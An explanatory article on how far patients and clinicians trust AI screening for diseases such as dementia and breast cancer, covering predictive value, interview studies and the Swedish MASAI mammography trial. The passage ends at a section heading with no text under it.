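# Trust in AI screening for non-communicable diseases, and whether patients accept results without a clinician

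## What an AI screening result says and what it means to trust it

Artificial intelligence (AI) screening uses software to look for signs of disease in people who have not been diagnosed with it. The software compares an input, such as a photograph of the retina, a mammogram or a heart-rhythm trace, with patterns learned from earlier patients' records, and produces a flag, a score or an all-clear. A clinician usually looks at the output before anyone acts on it, but some tools now give it directly to the patient.

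Most of these tools look for non-communicable diseases, which do not spread from person to person. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) lists cancers, cardiovascular disease, diabetes and chronic lung illness, all of which have long-term consequences and often need long-term care. Dementia is also a non-communicable disease. According to the World Health Organization (WHO)'s *The Global Health Observatory*, non-communicable diseases killed over 43 million people in 2021, three-quarters of all deaths unrelated to the pandemic. Many of these diseases develop for years without symptoms, which is the reason for testing people who feel well.

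### Screening and diagnosis

*NHS screening explained*, from Britain's National Health Service, compares screening to a sieve. Apparently healthy people take a test. Most pass through, which means they have a low chance of having the condition. Those left in the sieve have a higher chance and are offered further investigation. Nobody has yet received a diagnosis, the conclusion that a person has a disease, which doctors usually draw from several tests and their own judgment. In WHO's *A short guide to cancer screening* (2022), diagnosis is a later step in the same pathway, where doctors separate true cases from false positives (people whom the test flagged but who do not have the disease). The guide says screening tests "can only suggest the likelihood" that someone is at risk. They also produce false negatives, people who have the disease but get a normal result.

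The second test exists because the two tests do different jobs. A screening test has to be cheap, quick and safe enough to give to thousands of people with nothing wrong with them. Far fewer people have the confirmatory test, so it can be slower and riskier, such as a biopsy or a colonoscopy, which carries a small risk of perforating the bowel. *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results* reports that the English breast screening programme recalls about 4% of women for more imaging or a biopsy, and that about 77% of those recalled, some 65,000 women a year, turn out not to have cancer. These false positives occur in a programme that uses no AI and is working roughly as designed.

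### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Three numbers describe how well a test performs. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and how common the disease is among the people tested (its prevalence).

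Suppose that 1,000 people take a test, that 50 of them have the disease, and that the test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Cleared | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 people flagged, 45 are ill, so the positive predictive value is about 32%. Of the 860 cleared, 855 are well, which is over 99%. False alarms outnumber true ones because well people outnumber ill people by nineteen to one, and a tenth of 950 is more than nine-tenths of 50. As a formula:

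positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

Predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. In a group where 200 of every 1,000 people are ill, the same test flags 180 correctly and 80 wrongly, for a predictive value of 69%. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* gives a predictive value of about 9% for a mammogram with 90% sensitivity and a 9% false-positive rate in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. So if a tool looks convincing among hospital patients, a larger share of its positive results will be false among the general public, where disease is less common, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

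Real programmes give figures in this range. *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral* reports that 29% of the women whom breast screening referred in the Netherlands in 2019 had cancer. The proportion can be much lower in dementia screening. *Variation in dementia screening outcomes* describes a programme in which primary care staff screened 2,823 older people and flagged 654. Psychiatrists examined 595 of these and found dementia in 63, about one in ten. The proportion ranged from 4.6% to 18.5% across the four groups of staff who did the initial screening.

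### Two readings of "90% accurate"

In the example above, a patient who gets a positive result has a 32% chance of being ill. If she is told that the test is 90% accurate, she may well conclude that her chance is 90%. She would be confusing the probability of a positive result given the disease with the probability of the disease given a positive result, a mistake psychologists call the inverse fallacy.

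A clinician with the table in mind reads the same phrase as a description of the test, which is of little use for this patient until it is combined with how common the disease is among people like her. The flag has raised her chance of having the disease from 5% to 32%, which is a good reason for a second test but a poor one for treatment. The clinician may also want to know whether the 90% refers to sensitivity, specificity or overall accuracy. In the example, 90% sensitivity means five missed cases, and 90% specificity means 95 unnecessary appointments. Overall accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is less informative than either. It is also 90% here, but a "test" that cleared all 1,000 people without examining anyone would be 95% accurate.

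Clinicians often misjudge what a positive result means. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems that asked for a positive predictive value. Of the physicians, 69% got the breast cancer problem wrong and 87% the diabetes problem. The diabetes problem required the exact figure, allowing for rounding, so some wrong answers may have been close. The breast cancer problem had four answer options, so random guessing would have been wrong 75% of the time. On a score that combined correctness with confidence, the physicians did not do significantly better than the students. The sample is small, but the findings fit decades of earlier results, including a study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed a similar task.

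Part of the trouble is that Hefter and colleagues stated their problems in percentages, as information on tests usually is, and people reason better from counts such as "45 of the 140 people flagged". A patient may therefore hear the wrong number even when a clinician explains the software's result.

### Who looks at the result

Clinicians can be involved in AI screening to very different degrees. The table sets out four arrangements, from the most involvement to the least.

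| Arrangement | What the software does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | Marks or scores each case | Examines every case and decides |
| Sorting | Ranks cases, or selects those a clinician will see | Examines cases in that order, or only the selected ones |
| Result with a clinician available | Gives the patient a result | Answers questions and can override, without having interpreted the data first |
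| Result with no clinician | Gives the patient a result | Nothing, unless the patient goes to see one |

Sorting covers two practices that affect patients differently. Software that reorders a queue changes only how soon a clinician looks at each case. Software that filters the queue removes the cases it scores as low-risk, and nobody else examines those patients' images. These patients receive an autonomous result, one that reaches the patient or leads to action without a clinician interpreting the data first, even though the service employs many clinicians. In the 1,000-person example, a filter would leave 860 people unexamined, five of them ill. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an analysis of European data protection law, uses the category "partially automated" for such systems, which make the medical decision themselves and ask for human input only in certain instances.

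For some years, AI in medical imaging was most commonly used to reorder the cases awaiting review. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) catalogued 104 AI products for interpreting medical images that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Of these, 59% flagged suspicious cases for earlier review. Diabetic eye disease was the only application in which the software interpreted the examination without a clinician.

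The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes US doctors use to report their services, classifies software somewhat differently. Under its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, software is assistive if a physician must interpret its output, augmentative if it derives a clinically meaningful score or index without drawing a conclusion, and autonomous if it generates an interpretation independently. Autonomous software has three levels. At Level I, a physician decides whether to implement the recommendation; at Level II, there must be a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens; at Level III, the software starts the action and a physician oversees its performance. The scale has no level for a phone app used at home with no physician involved. Regulators look at a device's intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for and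 who may act on its output.

### What "trust" can mean

Researchers use the word "trust" loosely. Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, reviewed 40 studies of trust in healthcare AI. Only 15 defined trust, and no two definitions matched.

Trust in an AI screening result can mean at least four things. Perceived reliability is a person's confidence that a tool gives accurate and consistent results, whether or not it does. Acceptance is willingness to take the test or to receive its result. Reliance is acting on the result, by booking an appointment or by deciding that none is necessary. Warranted trust is confidence caused by the tool's actual trustworthiness, as defined in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020).

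People can think a tool is reliable and still refuse it. The radiologists interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* expected AI to shorten reading times and reduce errors, but they accepted it for interpreting mammograms only under human supervision. Some patients refuse a test without doubting it. An older adult quoted in *Dilemmas of early dementia screening among community-dwelling older adults* said "I'd rather not know," fearing a life of worry about a condition that might have no cure.

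Acceptance does not guarantee reliance either. Everyone flagged in *Variation in dementia screening outcomes* had agreed to be screened. Follow-through was good, but 59 of them (about 9%) never completed the second stage, so their positive results were left unresolved.

People may also have to rely on a system they don't highly trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. A patient who lives hours from the nearest specialist is in that position. Fear of liability may also give doctors a reason to follow the software, whether or not they trust it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, cite US experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI recommendations.

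A person may believe in, accept and act on a tool without warranted trust, for instance because its app looks professional. The case is harder if one of the five ill people whom the test in the example cleared knew the figures, felt reassured and went home. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, her trust was warranted, because it rested on the test's record of being right for over 99% of the people it cleared. Raees and Papangelis use a stricter standard, appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They count accepting incorrect advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance, so by their standard she over-relied. But she had only the result, and a patient in that position can almost never tell that it is wrong, whereas a radiologist looking at the mammogram sometimes can. For an autonomous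 result, then, it is realistic to expect only warranted trust from patients, and whoever tests the tool and reports how it performs is responsible for earning that trust.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in AI is always trust that the system will fulfil a particular contract, which should be explicit. A screening tool could have at least two such contracts, to detect the disease when it is present and to avoid false alarms, and it can fulfil one without fulfilling the other.

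Some philosophers argue that patients can rely on an AI but cannot trust it. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) draws on Annette Baier's view that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, which a clinician may have and software cannot. This is a fair point about the word "trust", and it may explain some of the unease that accuracy figures do not remove. But patients may still be trusting the people behind the tool. Mertz and colleagues list an interview study of Swedish women in which trust in the healthcare system determined trust in AI for mammography.

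### What patients, caregivers and clinicians stand to lose

A false alarm means further tests for patients, with their costs and complications, and worry that can last up to three years. It can also put them off screening. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites an analysis of over 3.5 million screenings in which 77% of women came back after a correct all-clear, compared with 61% after a false positive that led to short-interval follow-up. In separate population data, women who stayed away after a false positive had more than three times the odds of a cancer appearing between screening rounds, so false positives may lead to missed cases. A missed case delays diagnosis, and WHO warns that after a normal result patients and their doctors may ignore important symptoms.

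Caregivers, usually relatives, matter most in dementia. The older adults in *Dilemmas of early dementia screening among community-dwelling older adults* expected an abnormal result to bring supervision, medical visits and disrupted family routines. A false alarm can cause these unnecessarily. Participants in the research reviewed by *Attitudes and Preferences Towards Screening for Dementia* valued having time to prepare, which a missed case takes away. The same review reports a worry that people will mistake a risk score for a diagnosis.

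False alarms add to clinicians' workload, since every flag needs an appointment with services that are often stretched. A missed case can lead to a lawsuit. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, and another in which 41% of European radiologists expected to carry the legal responsibility for an AI system's adverse outcome. Some hospitals also keep a permanent record of the software's findings on the image, so a radiologist who dismisses a flag leaves evidence of the decision. This gives clinicians a reason to investigate flags they doubt, and most of the people who undergo the extra tests do not have the disease.

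## Cognitive and mental health screening: interviews with patients, caregivers and clinicians

An estimated 75% of dementia cases worldwide, and 93% of those in China, go undetected, according to figures cited in *The Speculative Future of Conversational AI for Neurocognitive Disorder Screening* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2026). People in China usually go to a hospital for a memory test only when their symptoms have become hard to ignore. Hu and colleagues asked whether conversational AI, software that talks a person through such a test, could bring screening into homes and community centres, and what patients, relatives and clinicians would want from it. Their paper uses "NCD" to mean neurocognitive disorder, which covers dementia and milder impairments of the same kind, not non-communicable disease.

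Researchers interviewed 36 people from seven Chinese cities: 24 aged 60 or over, 7 unpaid family caregivers and 5 hospital clinicians. Of the older people, four had a mild disorder, seven felt that their memory was declining, five had tested as healthy and eight had never had a test. The older people and caregivers first tried parts of two existing tests, the Montreal Cognitive Assessment and a Hong Kong test built around a conversation about grocery shopping. Everyone then watched a video in which a human and an AI each gave both tests. The researchers had no working product, and nobody received a result from an AI.

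Patients and caregivers liked the idea of testing at home, mostly for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. They disliked queuing for appointments, and some said that even a doctor's white coat made them nervous. One 64-year-old man had symptoms his family could see, but he refused a test because he did not want to lose face in front of his children. A home test would let people avoid queues and doctors and be tested in private, and they could want it for those reasons without having any view on whether the result would be right.

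### Where patients, caregivers and clinicians disagreed

Patients and caregivers disagreed most sharply with clinicians over immediate diagnosis. They wanted the AI to tell them straight away what was wrong and what to do about it. The clinicians thought this should be strictly prohibited, because a poor score on a memory test does not establish its cause, and a diagnosis often requires brain scans as well. General practitioners (GPs) in England described the same difficulty in *Using artificial intelligence (CognoSpeak™) in memory assessments* (Illingworth, Mutlow and colleagues, 2026), a study of 18 GPs' views on a talking avatar that assesses memory problems from speech. Anxiety and depression also impair memory, and many patients have both a mood disorder and dementia.

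One of the Chinese clinicians suggested that the AI could instead tell people they may have early signs of cognitive decline and should see a professional as soon as possible. A frightened person may not hear much difference between that and a diagnosis. Hu and colleagues report that the clinicians themselves worried people would take whatever the AI told them as a formal diagnosis. Careful wording may therefore protect the clinician's role without changing what the patient believes.

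Patients differed widely on how reliable they thought the tool was. One woman of 75 said "Digital things do not lie to anybody." Software has no motive to deceive her, but its results can still be wrong. Other patients wanted evidence that the tool worked, and two women who had previously tested as healthy thought a doctor or other professional should be present. The clinicians would treat the result only as a suggestion about whether to seek a consultation. Participants did not always trust hospital results either, and one had torn hers up because she did not believe it.

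Patients also wanted emotional support. Several said that repeated mistakes would embarrass them, and they hoped the AI would comfort them, praise them or let them try again. The clinicians agreed that people need some reassurance, since distressed patients may give up halfway. But a standardised test compares people who took it the same way, so a second attempt changes what the score means. Patients also suggested that the AI tell them they were doing well compared with their peers, but that is what the test is meant to find out. One clinician offered a compromise from her own practice, where experienced assessors use fixed phrases, such as telling the patient that a question is a bit hard, and then move on. This disagreement seems solvable, because software can give everyone the same limited reassurance more consistently than a person can.

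The clinicians recommended testing every 6 to 12 months for people at risk, and every 1 to 3 months for patients whose treatment they were monitoring. Some anxious participants wanted to be tested monthly, weekly or even daily. The clinicians objected that people get better at a test by repeating it, so a score can hold steady while memory declines. *Detecting CSF-validated Alzheimer's disease from spontaneous speech in German* (2026) also lists these practice effects among the weaknesses of standard cognitive tests. One participant in China hoped that practice would raise his scores, which would make the test less useful for detecting decline. Hu and colleagues suggest rotating between different tests.

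Rotation would not prevent false alarms from accumulating. If a test has 90% specificity and its errors are independent, a healthy person who takes it every month has about a 72% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Real errors are probably not independent, since someone with little schooling may fail every time, but frequent testing would still worry many healthy people. Other participants would stop testing after one normal result, which is risky with a disease that develops over years.

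Patients and clinicians also wanted different things from the report. One woman asked for a score of 60, 70 or 80 and no medical jargon. The clinicians wanted separate scores for each cognitive ability, a log of the session and, in some cases, a video. One of them would use the video to check whether anybody nearby was prompting the patient. If a husband supplies the date or a forgotten word, the test no longer measures only his wife's memory. Noise at home is another problem, because a person who mishears a question may seem forgetful. The same software could produce both the short report and the long one, and Hu and colleagues class the difference as an additional demand from clinicians rather than a conflict. A video would let a neurologist trust a home test, but it has the drawback of also recording the patient's home.

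People within each group disagreed about how bad results should be shared. One woman wanted her family to know first so that they could help her. Another, aged 62, wanted her scores immediately after the test, unless they were bad. No software can do this for her, because withholding a score would reveal that it was bad. Her son, interviewed as her caregiver, did not want to pass on bad news. One clinician said that when results are terrible, her team usually tells the patient that the test went fine and explains the severity to the family. Software that shows every user the result immediately would end that practice. Hu and colleagues expect preferences about disclosure to differ between cultures and health systems.

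### The caregiver's part

Caregivers mostly agreed with patients about what the AI should deliver. In China, adult children and spouses provide most dementia care, and they often notice the first signs, book the appointment, travel to the hospital and try to make sense of the result. Home screening would save them much of this work. Some caregivers doubted that their relative could manage the software alone, though the older participants were mostly confident that they could. One caregiver asked for an online assistant who could take over when something went wrong.

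Younger caregivers also worried more about privacy. A 28-year-old woman who looked after her grandmother did not want the AI to collect information about her or anyone else in the room. An older participant saw no privacy problem in a few questions and answers. The patient's consent alone would not cover information about other people, and Hu and colleagues recommend asking both the patient and the caregiver for consent.

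The English GPs said that relatives often push for an assessment the patient does not want, as Illingworth and colleagues found. A phone test would make this easier because the family would not have to persuade the patient to see a doctor. It might have brought earlier help to the man who refused to lose face, but it could also give other patients a result they had chosen not to seek.

### What imagined screening cannot show

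The clinicians in the Chinese study all worked in neurology or neurorehabilitation departments in Beijing and Tianjin. They did not want the software to make diagnoses that they make themselves, and a doctor in a rural clinic with no neurologist nearby might set different limits on it. Two of the seven caregivers were 23-year-old men whose parents were in their early sixties and had never had a memory test, so they had little experience of dementia care. Recruiting partly through social media and holding interviews online probably favoured people at ease with technology. Hu and colleagues illustrate most views with a few participants and do not report how many held each one, so readers cannot tell whether five or twenty of the 24 older people wanted an immediate diagnosis.

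The video also limits the findings. Participants' reactions to it can show what they think they would accept, but not whether they would see a doctor after a bad result or stay at home after a good one. The video also showed an AI giving tests that doctors already use, whereas many of the tools now in development infer impairment from pauses, vocabulary or the way a person retells a story. Patients who would accept a machine that reads out familiar questions may feel differently about one that analyses how they talk.

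### Trust in tools that infer a mental state

*Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (2025) studies reactions to tools that estimate a person's emotional or behavioural state from phone and wearable data, such as movement, location and voice. In 2023, Rai, Hurley and colleagues interviewed 20 adolescents, 20 caregivers, 20 clinicians and 20 developers in the United States, and counted how many people in each group mentioned each condition for trusting a tool's output.

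| Condition for trusting the output | Adolescents | Caregivers | Clinicians | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with other sources the person trusts | 5 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Agrees with the person's own beliefs and experience | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Comes with evidence of accuracy and validation | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Comes from a model with open, representative training | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Rests on clear criteria for classifying people | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
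| Supports the clinician's judgment and does not replace it | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Three caregivers brought up accuracy, but others may also have cared about it, since the conversations were open-ended. Caregivers talked more about confirmation from someone they trusted. One said she would take her child to a doctor whatever the computer's result, and would believe it once a second or third opinion agreed. Endorsement also mattered. A clinician reported that patients questioned tools from Google or Amazon but not those from the Veterans Affairs health system, which the US government runs. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend that AI for dementia screening disclose whether a major public hospital or research institute has verified it.

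Rai and colleagues were most troubled by how readily people trusted outputs that matched what they already believed. Agreement is a reasonable first check on an unproven tool, but it leads people to trust the tool when they learn nothing new from it. The problem is worse in dementia because people tend to become less aware of their difficulties as their impairment grows, so those with the most to learn from a positive result may be the most inclined to reject it.

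Psychologists in Denmark also trusted an AI model more when it agreed with their own judgement. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) observed five of the nine members of an online clinic's screening team. The psychologists used a model that predicts from patients' questionnaire answers whether they need treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. They worked through four fictional patients, comparing the model's prediction and explanation with their own reading of the record. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me."

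That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was trained on the treatments that the clinic's own psychologists had chosen for 1,068 past patients. A model trained on a team's choices will tend to agree with the team, even where the team is wrong. The software did have one benefit that agreement can't explain. In the case of a man afraid of bridges, whose total scores were all low, several psychologists overlooked an answer that pointed to a phobia until the software displayed it.

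The psychologists also made a distinction that the Chinese interviewees had not. They would let the model send clear cases straight to an interview, but not reject anyone or make a diagnosis. A wrong rejection leaves a person without treatment, while a wrong pass takes up about an hour of a psychologist's time and causes the patient some disappointment. They also set conditions for passing patients. They wanted the software to check for suicide risk and read what patients had written in their own words, which it could not do. The model could also choose only among four treatments that the clinic offers, so it could not indicate that a patient belonged somewhere else.

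Kelly and colleagues did not show the psychologists any accuracy figures. For past patients left out of the training data, the model's recommendation matched the clinic's choice of treatment about 79% of the time, averaged over the four conditions. The psychologists said they would want validation data before relying on the model. Their trust was provisional after an hour with the software, using cases the researchers had picked.

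Trust appeared much stronger in a South Korean survey that compared AI with questionnaires. *AI-based early mental health screening for local public officials* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from 126 of the 412 officials invited in Gyeonggi Province. Of the 126, 73.8% trusted AI results more than conventional self-report questionnaires, and 84.9% would take regular AI assessments. The survey did not ask whether they would believe an AI over a psychiatrist, so it does not show that people prefer AI to clinicians. Only 3.2% had ever used an AI assessment, so nearly all of them were describing what they expected.

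Like the form, the AI in the study relied on what people chose to disclose. It was a general-purpose language model that presented fixed questions and analysed people's typed answers. Many studies have validated the standard depression and anxiety questionnaires, but Lee and colleagues did not check their system against any clinical assessment, so the officials may have preferred the less proven of two self-report methods.

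Stigma probably explains part of this. Among the officials, 54.8% thought colleagues might judge them badly for seeking counselling, and 81.7% thought AI screening could reduce the stigma. In a statistical model, believing that AI screening reduces stigma predicted acceptance almost as strongly as trusting its results. The man in China who would not take a memory test in front of his children had a similar reason for wanting privacy. Some of the enthusiasm for AI screening in both countries comes from a wish not to be seen being tested, which accuracy studies don't measure.

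### How accurate AI cognitive screening is

Participants in these studies asked for several kinds of evidence. Clinicians wanted long-term studies under real conditions and results they could compare with established diagnostic criteria. A caregiver in the American study wanted validation on a recognised group of patients. The English GPs wanted to know how well a speech test works with other languages, and with people who have learning difficulties or are not used to being tested.

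*Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* (Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood, 2025) is the broadest summary of speech analysis, covering 54 studies. Mild cognitive impairment is a measurable decline that does not yet prevent independent living. Pooling the studies that reported each figure, the review estimated a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 77% for telling people with the condition from unimpaired people. Most studies were small, and only four tested people remotely, as home screening would. The review also reports no variation between studies beyond chance, which is hard to believe because the sensitivities of individual studies range from 44% to 89%. This makes the pooled figures look more certain than they are.

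*Evaluating the Accuracy of Remote Questionnaire and Speech Measures* (Ashish and Turner, 2026) comes closer to real screening conditions. It uses data from 7,268 people in a large American study of Alzheimer's disease, who answered questions about their memory and retold short stories to a smartphone app. About 8% reported that a health professional had already diagnosed them with a memory problem, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Ashish and Turner built their model on three-quarters of the participants and tested it on the remaining 1,817, where it had 87% sensitivity and 75% specificity. It would flag about 550 of those 1,817 people, of whom about 125 had reported a diagnosis, a positive predictive value of 23%.

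The speech test added little accuracy. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a test separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores as more impaired than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The questionnaire and basic facts such as age and education reached an AUC of 0.857 without the speech test and 0.875 with it. The questionnaire also had an unfair advantage, because 97% of the people with a diagnosis said they were worried about their memory, and the diagnosis itself may have caused that worry. Ashish and Turner acknowledge this and call for a comparison with diagnoses that clinicians make independently. Early dementia would be harder to detect in people who have not noticed any symptoms.

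*Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults* (2026) has a more basic limitation, because it tested methods for identifying people who believed their thinking had declined, not people diagnosed with cognitive decline. A single question could have established that belief. The best method, which used a Google language model to analyse answers to a chatbot interview, was 74% accurate.

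Other studies use firmer standards and get middling results. *Development and validation of the DCOS (Digitalised Combined Objective‐Subjective cognitive screening)* (2025) describes a five-minute spoken test that its developers compared with an established memory test from Hong Kong. It reached an AUC of 0.75 among the 977 people whose data they used to build it, and tests usually perform better on such data than on new patients. König, Tröger and colleagues (2026), in *Speech‐based digital cognitive assessment for clinical trials*, gave an automated speech test, mostly by phone, to 736 people in Spain, Scotland, Germany and Sweden. It separated impaired from unimpaired groups. When they compared it with signs of Alzheimer's disease in spinal fluid, the AUC ranged from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.82. This is one of the few studies that partly address the GPs' question about languages.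 Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the test, and König and colleagues state that such tests are not intended to diagnose specific conditions.

CognoSpeak, the avatar that the English GPs discussed, has less evidence behind it than its profile suggests. According to Illingworth and colleagues, it performs about as well as a short pen-and-paper test that GPs already use. In *CognoSpeak*, Pahar, Tao and colleagues (2025) report that fewer than 3% of participants viewed the system or its virtual clinicians negatively, but their accuracy results come from 126 people, only eight of whom had dementia. With so few cases, correctly identifying one more or one fewer changes the sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points. A larger trial is under way and aims to make the tool easier to use for people from ethnic minorities and those whose first language is not English.

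GPs objected to CognoSpeak's proposal to refer patients with a probability of dementia above 50%, which one GP compared to flipping a coin. The comparison is slightly unfair, since for most patients a 50% chance would be far above their starting risk and well worth knowing. The stronger objection is that someone with a 45% chance would not be referred. The people flagged in Ashish and Turner's study had a 23% chance on average. A lower threshold would find more cases but also send more healthy people to memory clinics, where waits in parts of the UK are already up to two years.

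On this evidence, the better-tested tools can support advice to see a doctor, which the Chinese clinicians were willing to allow, but not the immediate diagnosis that patients and caregivers wanted. The case for using them to reassure people is also weak. In Ashish and Turner's test group, 98.6% of the people cleared had reported no diagnosis, but so had 92% of everyone tested. If half of the people tested were impaired, as might happen among patients whose GP already suspects dementia, about one in seven of those cleared would be impaired. One GP asked where a worried patient should go when the software puts them below the threshold for referral. Illingworth and colleagues leave the tool's place in the pathway to further research.

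## Breast cancer screening: AI beside the radiologist

The evidence on AI is much stronger for breast screening than for memory tests. Researchers have tested the software in working screening programmes, including a Swedish one where they randomised about 106,000 women and followed them for two years. In most of these studies radiologists also read the images, so the results depend on how radiologists use the software as well as on its accuracy.

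Double reading was a safeguard against human error in breast screening long before AI. In England two trained readers examine every mammogram and a third decides if they disagree, as Gatting, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) explain in *Acceptability of artificial intelligence in breast screening*. Germany also uses two readers, and radiologists may settle difficult cases together at a consensus conference, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. European guidelines recommend double reading, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to staff it. Fewer than 1% of mammograms in the British programme show signs of cancer, so both readers spend most of their time checking mammograms that show none. Readers still miss cancers, and *AI software as a third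 reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures from 2011 to 2016 in which screening found only 70% to 72% of them.

Software can enter this process at several points. It can replace the second reader, so that one person and one program each read the image, or it can assist a reader by marking suspicious areas. It can also sort images by risk, and low-risk images may then go to one radiologist instead of two, or to none. In principle, it could replace every human reader. Some researchers have also added it as a third reader alongside the usual two.

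AI has had some success as a replacement for the second radiologist. In a 2023 Stockholm study led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute, one radiologist plus AI performed on a par with two radiologists and produced fewer false positives, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. For a British analysis of 115,973 old scans, ICT&Health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* reports 9.33 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI as second reader, against 7.54 for the first human reader alone. This comparison cannot show that AI is a good substitute for a second human reader, who would also have found cancers that the first one missed.

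### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial is the largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening to have reported results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women attending routine screening to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The program also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

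The table combines the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with earlier figures on detection from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnostic performance.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
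| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers while doing 44% less reading. Using one reader instead of two for every examination would have cut the reading by half, so a 44% cut means that nearly nine in ten examinations had a single human reader.

A screening programme also has to monitor interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal result and before the next appointment, or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and some are cancers that a reader missed. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and it did. The estimated change was a 12% fall, but the uncertainty ranges from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the difference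 may be chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which the trial can't establish. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but these numbers are small and Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but some of it may come from cancers that never needed treatment. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which appear afterwards. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced within the two years. Some would have surfaced later, and finding them early may have spared those women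 harsher treatment or saved their lives. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Such overdiagnosis raises measured sensitivity just as useful detection does.

In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel notes that most of the additional cancers in the AI group were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of genuine benefit. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are often the ones suspected of being harmless. But a small tumour that has not spread may be slow-growing, and Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The next round of screening should help show whether the software brought detection forward, because if it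 did, fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group.

The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, lists these limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). He adds that the researchers did not record ethnicity, so they could not check whether the software works equally well for different ethnic groups.

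In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every image, so the trial did not test AI alone. Jessie Gommers, the trial's first author, said in The ASCO Post article *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the study "does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI." The trial does support using AI in place of the second radiologist for most women, as many Swedish regions have already started to do.

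England is first running its own trial, EDITH, which began in November 2026 and is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read each image, Zhang (2026) reports for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. If the trial goes well, some images may need only one reader. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomed EDITH but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

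### Letting the software clear images alone

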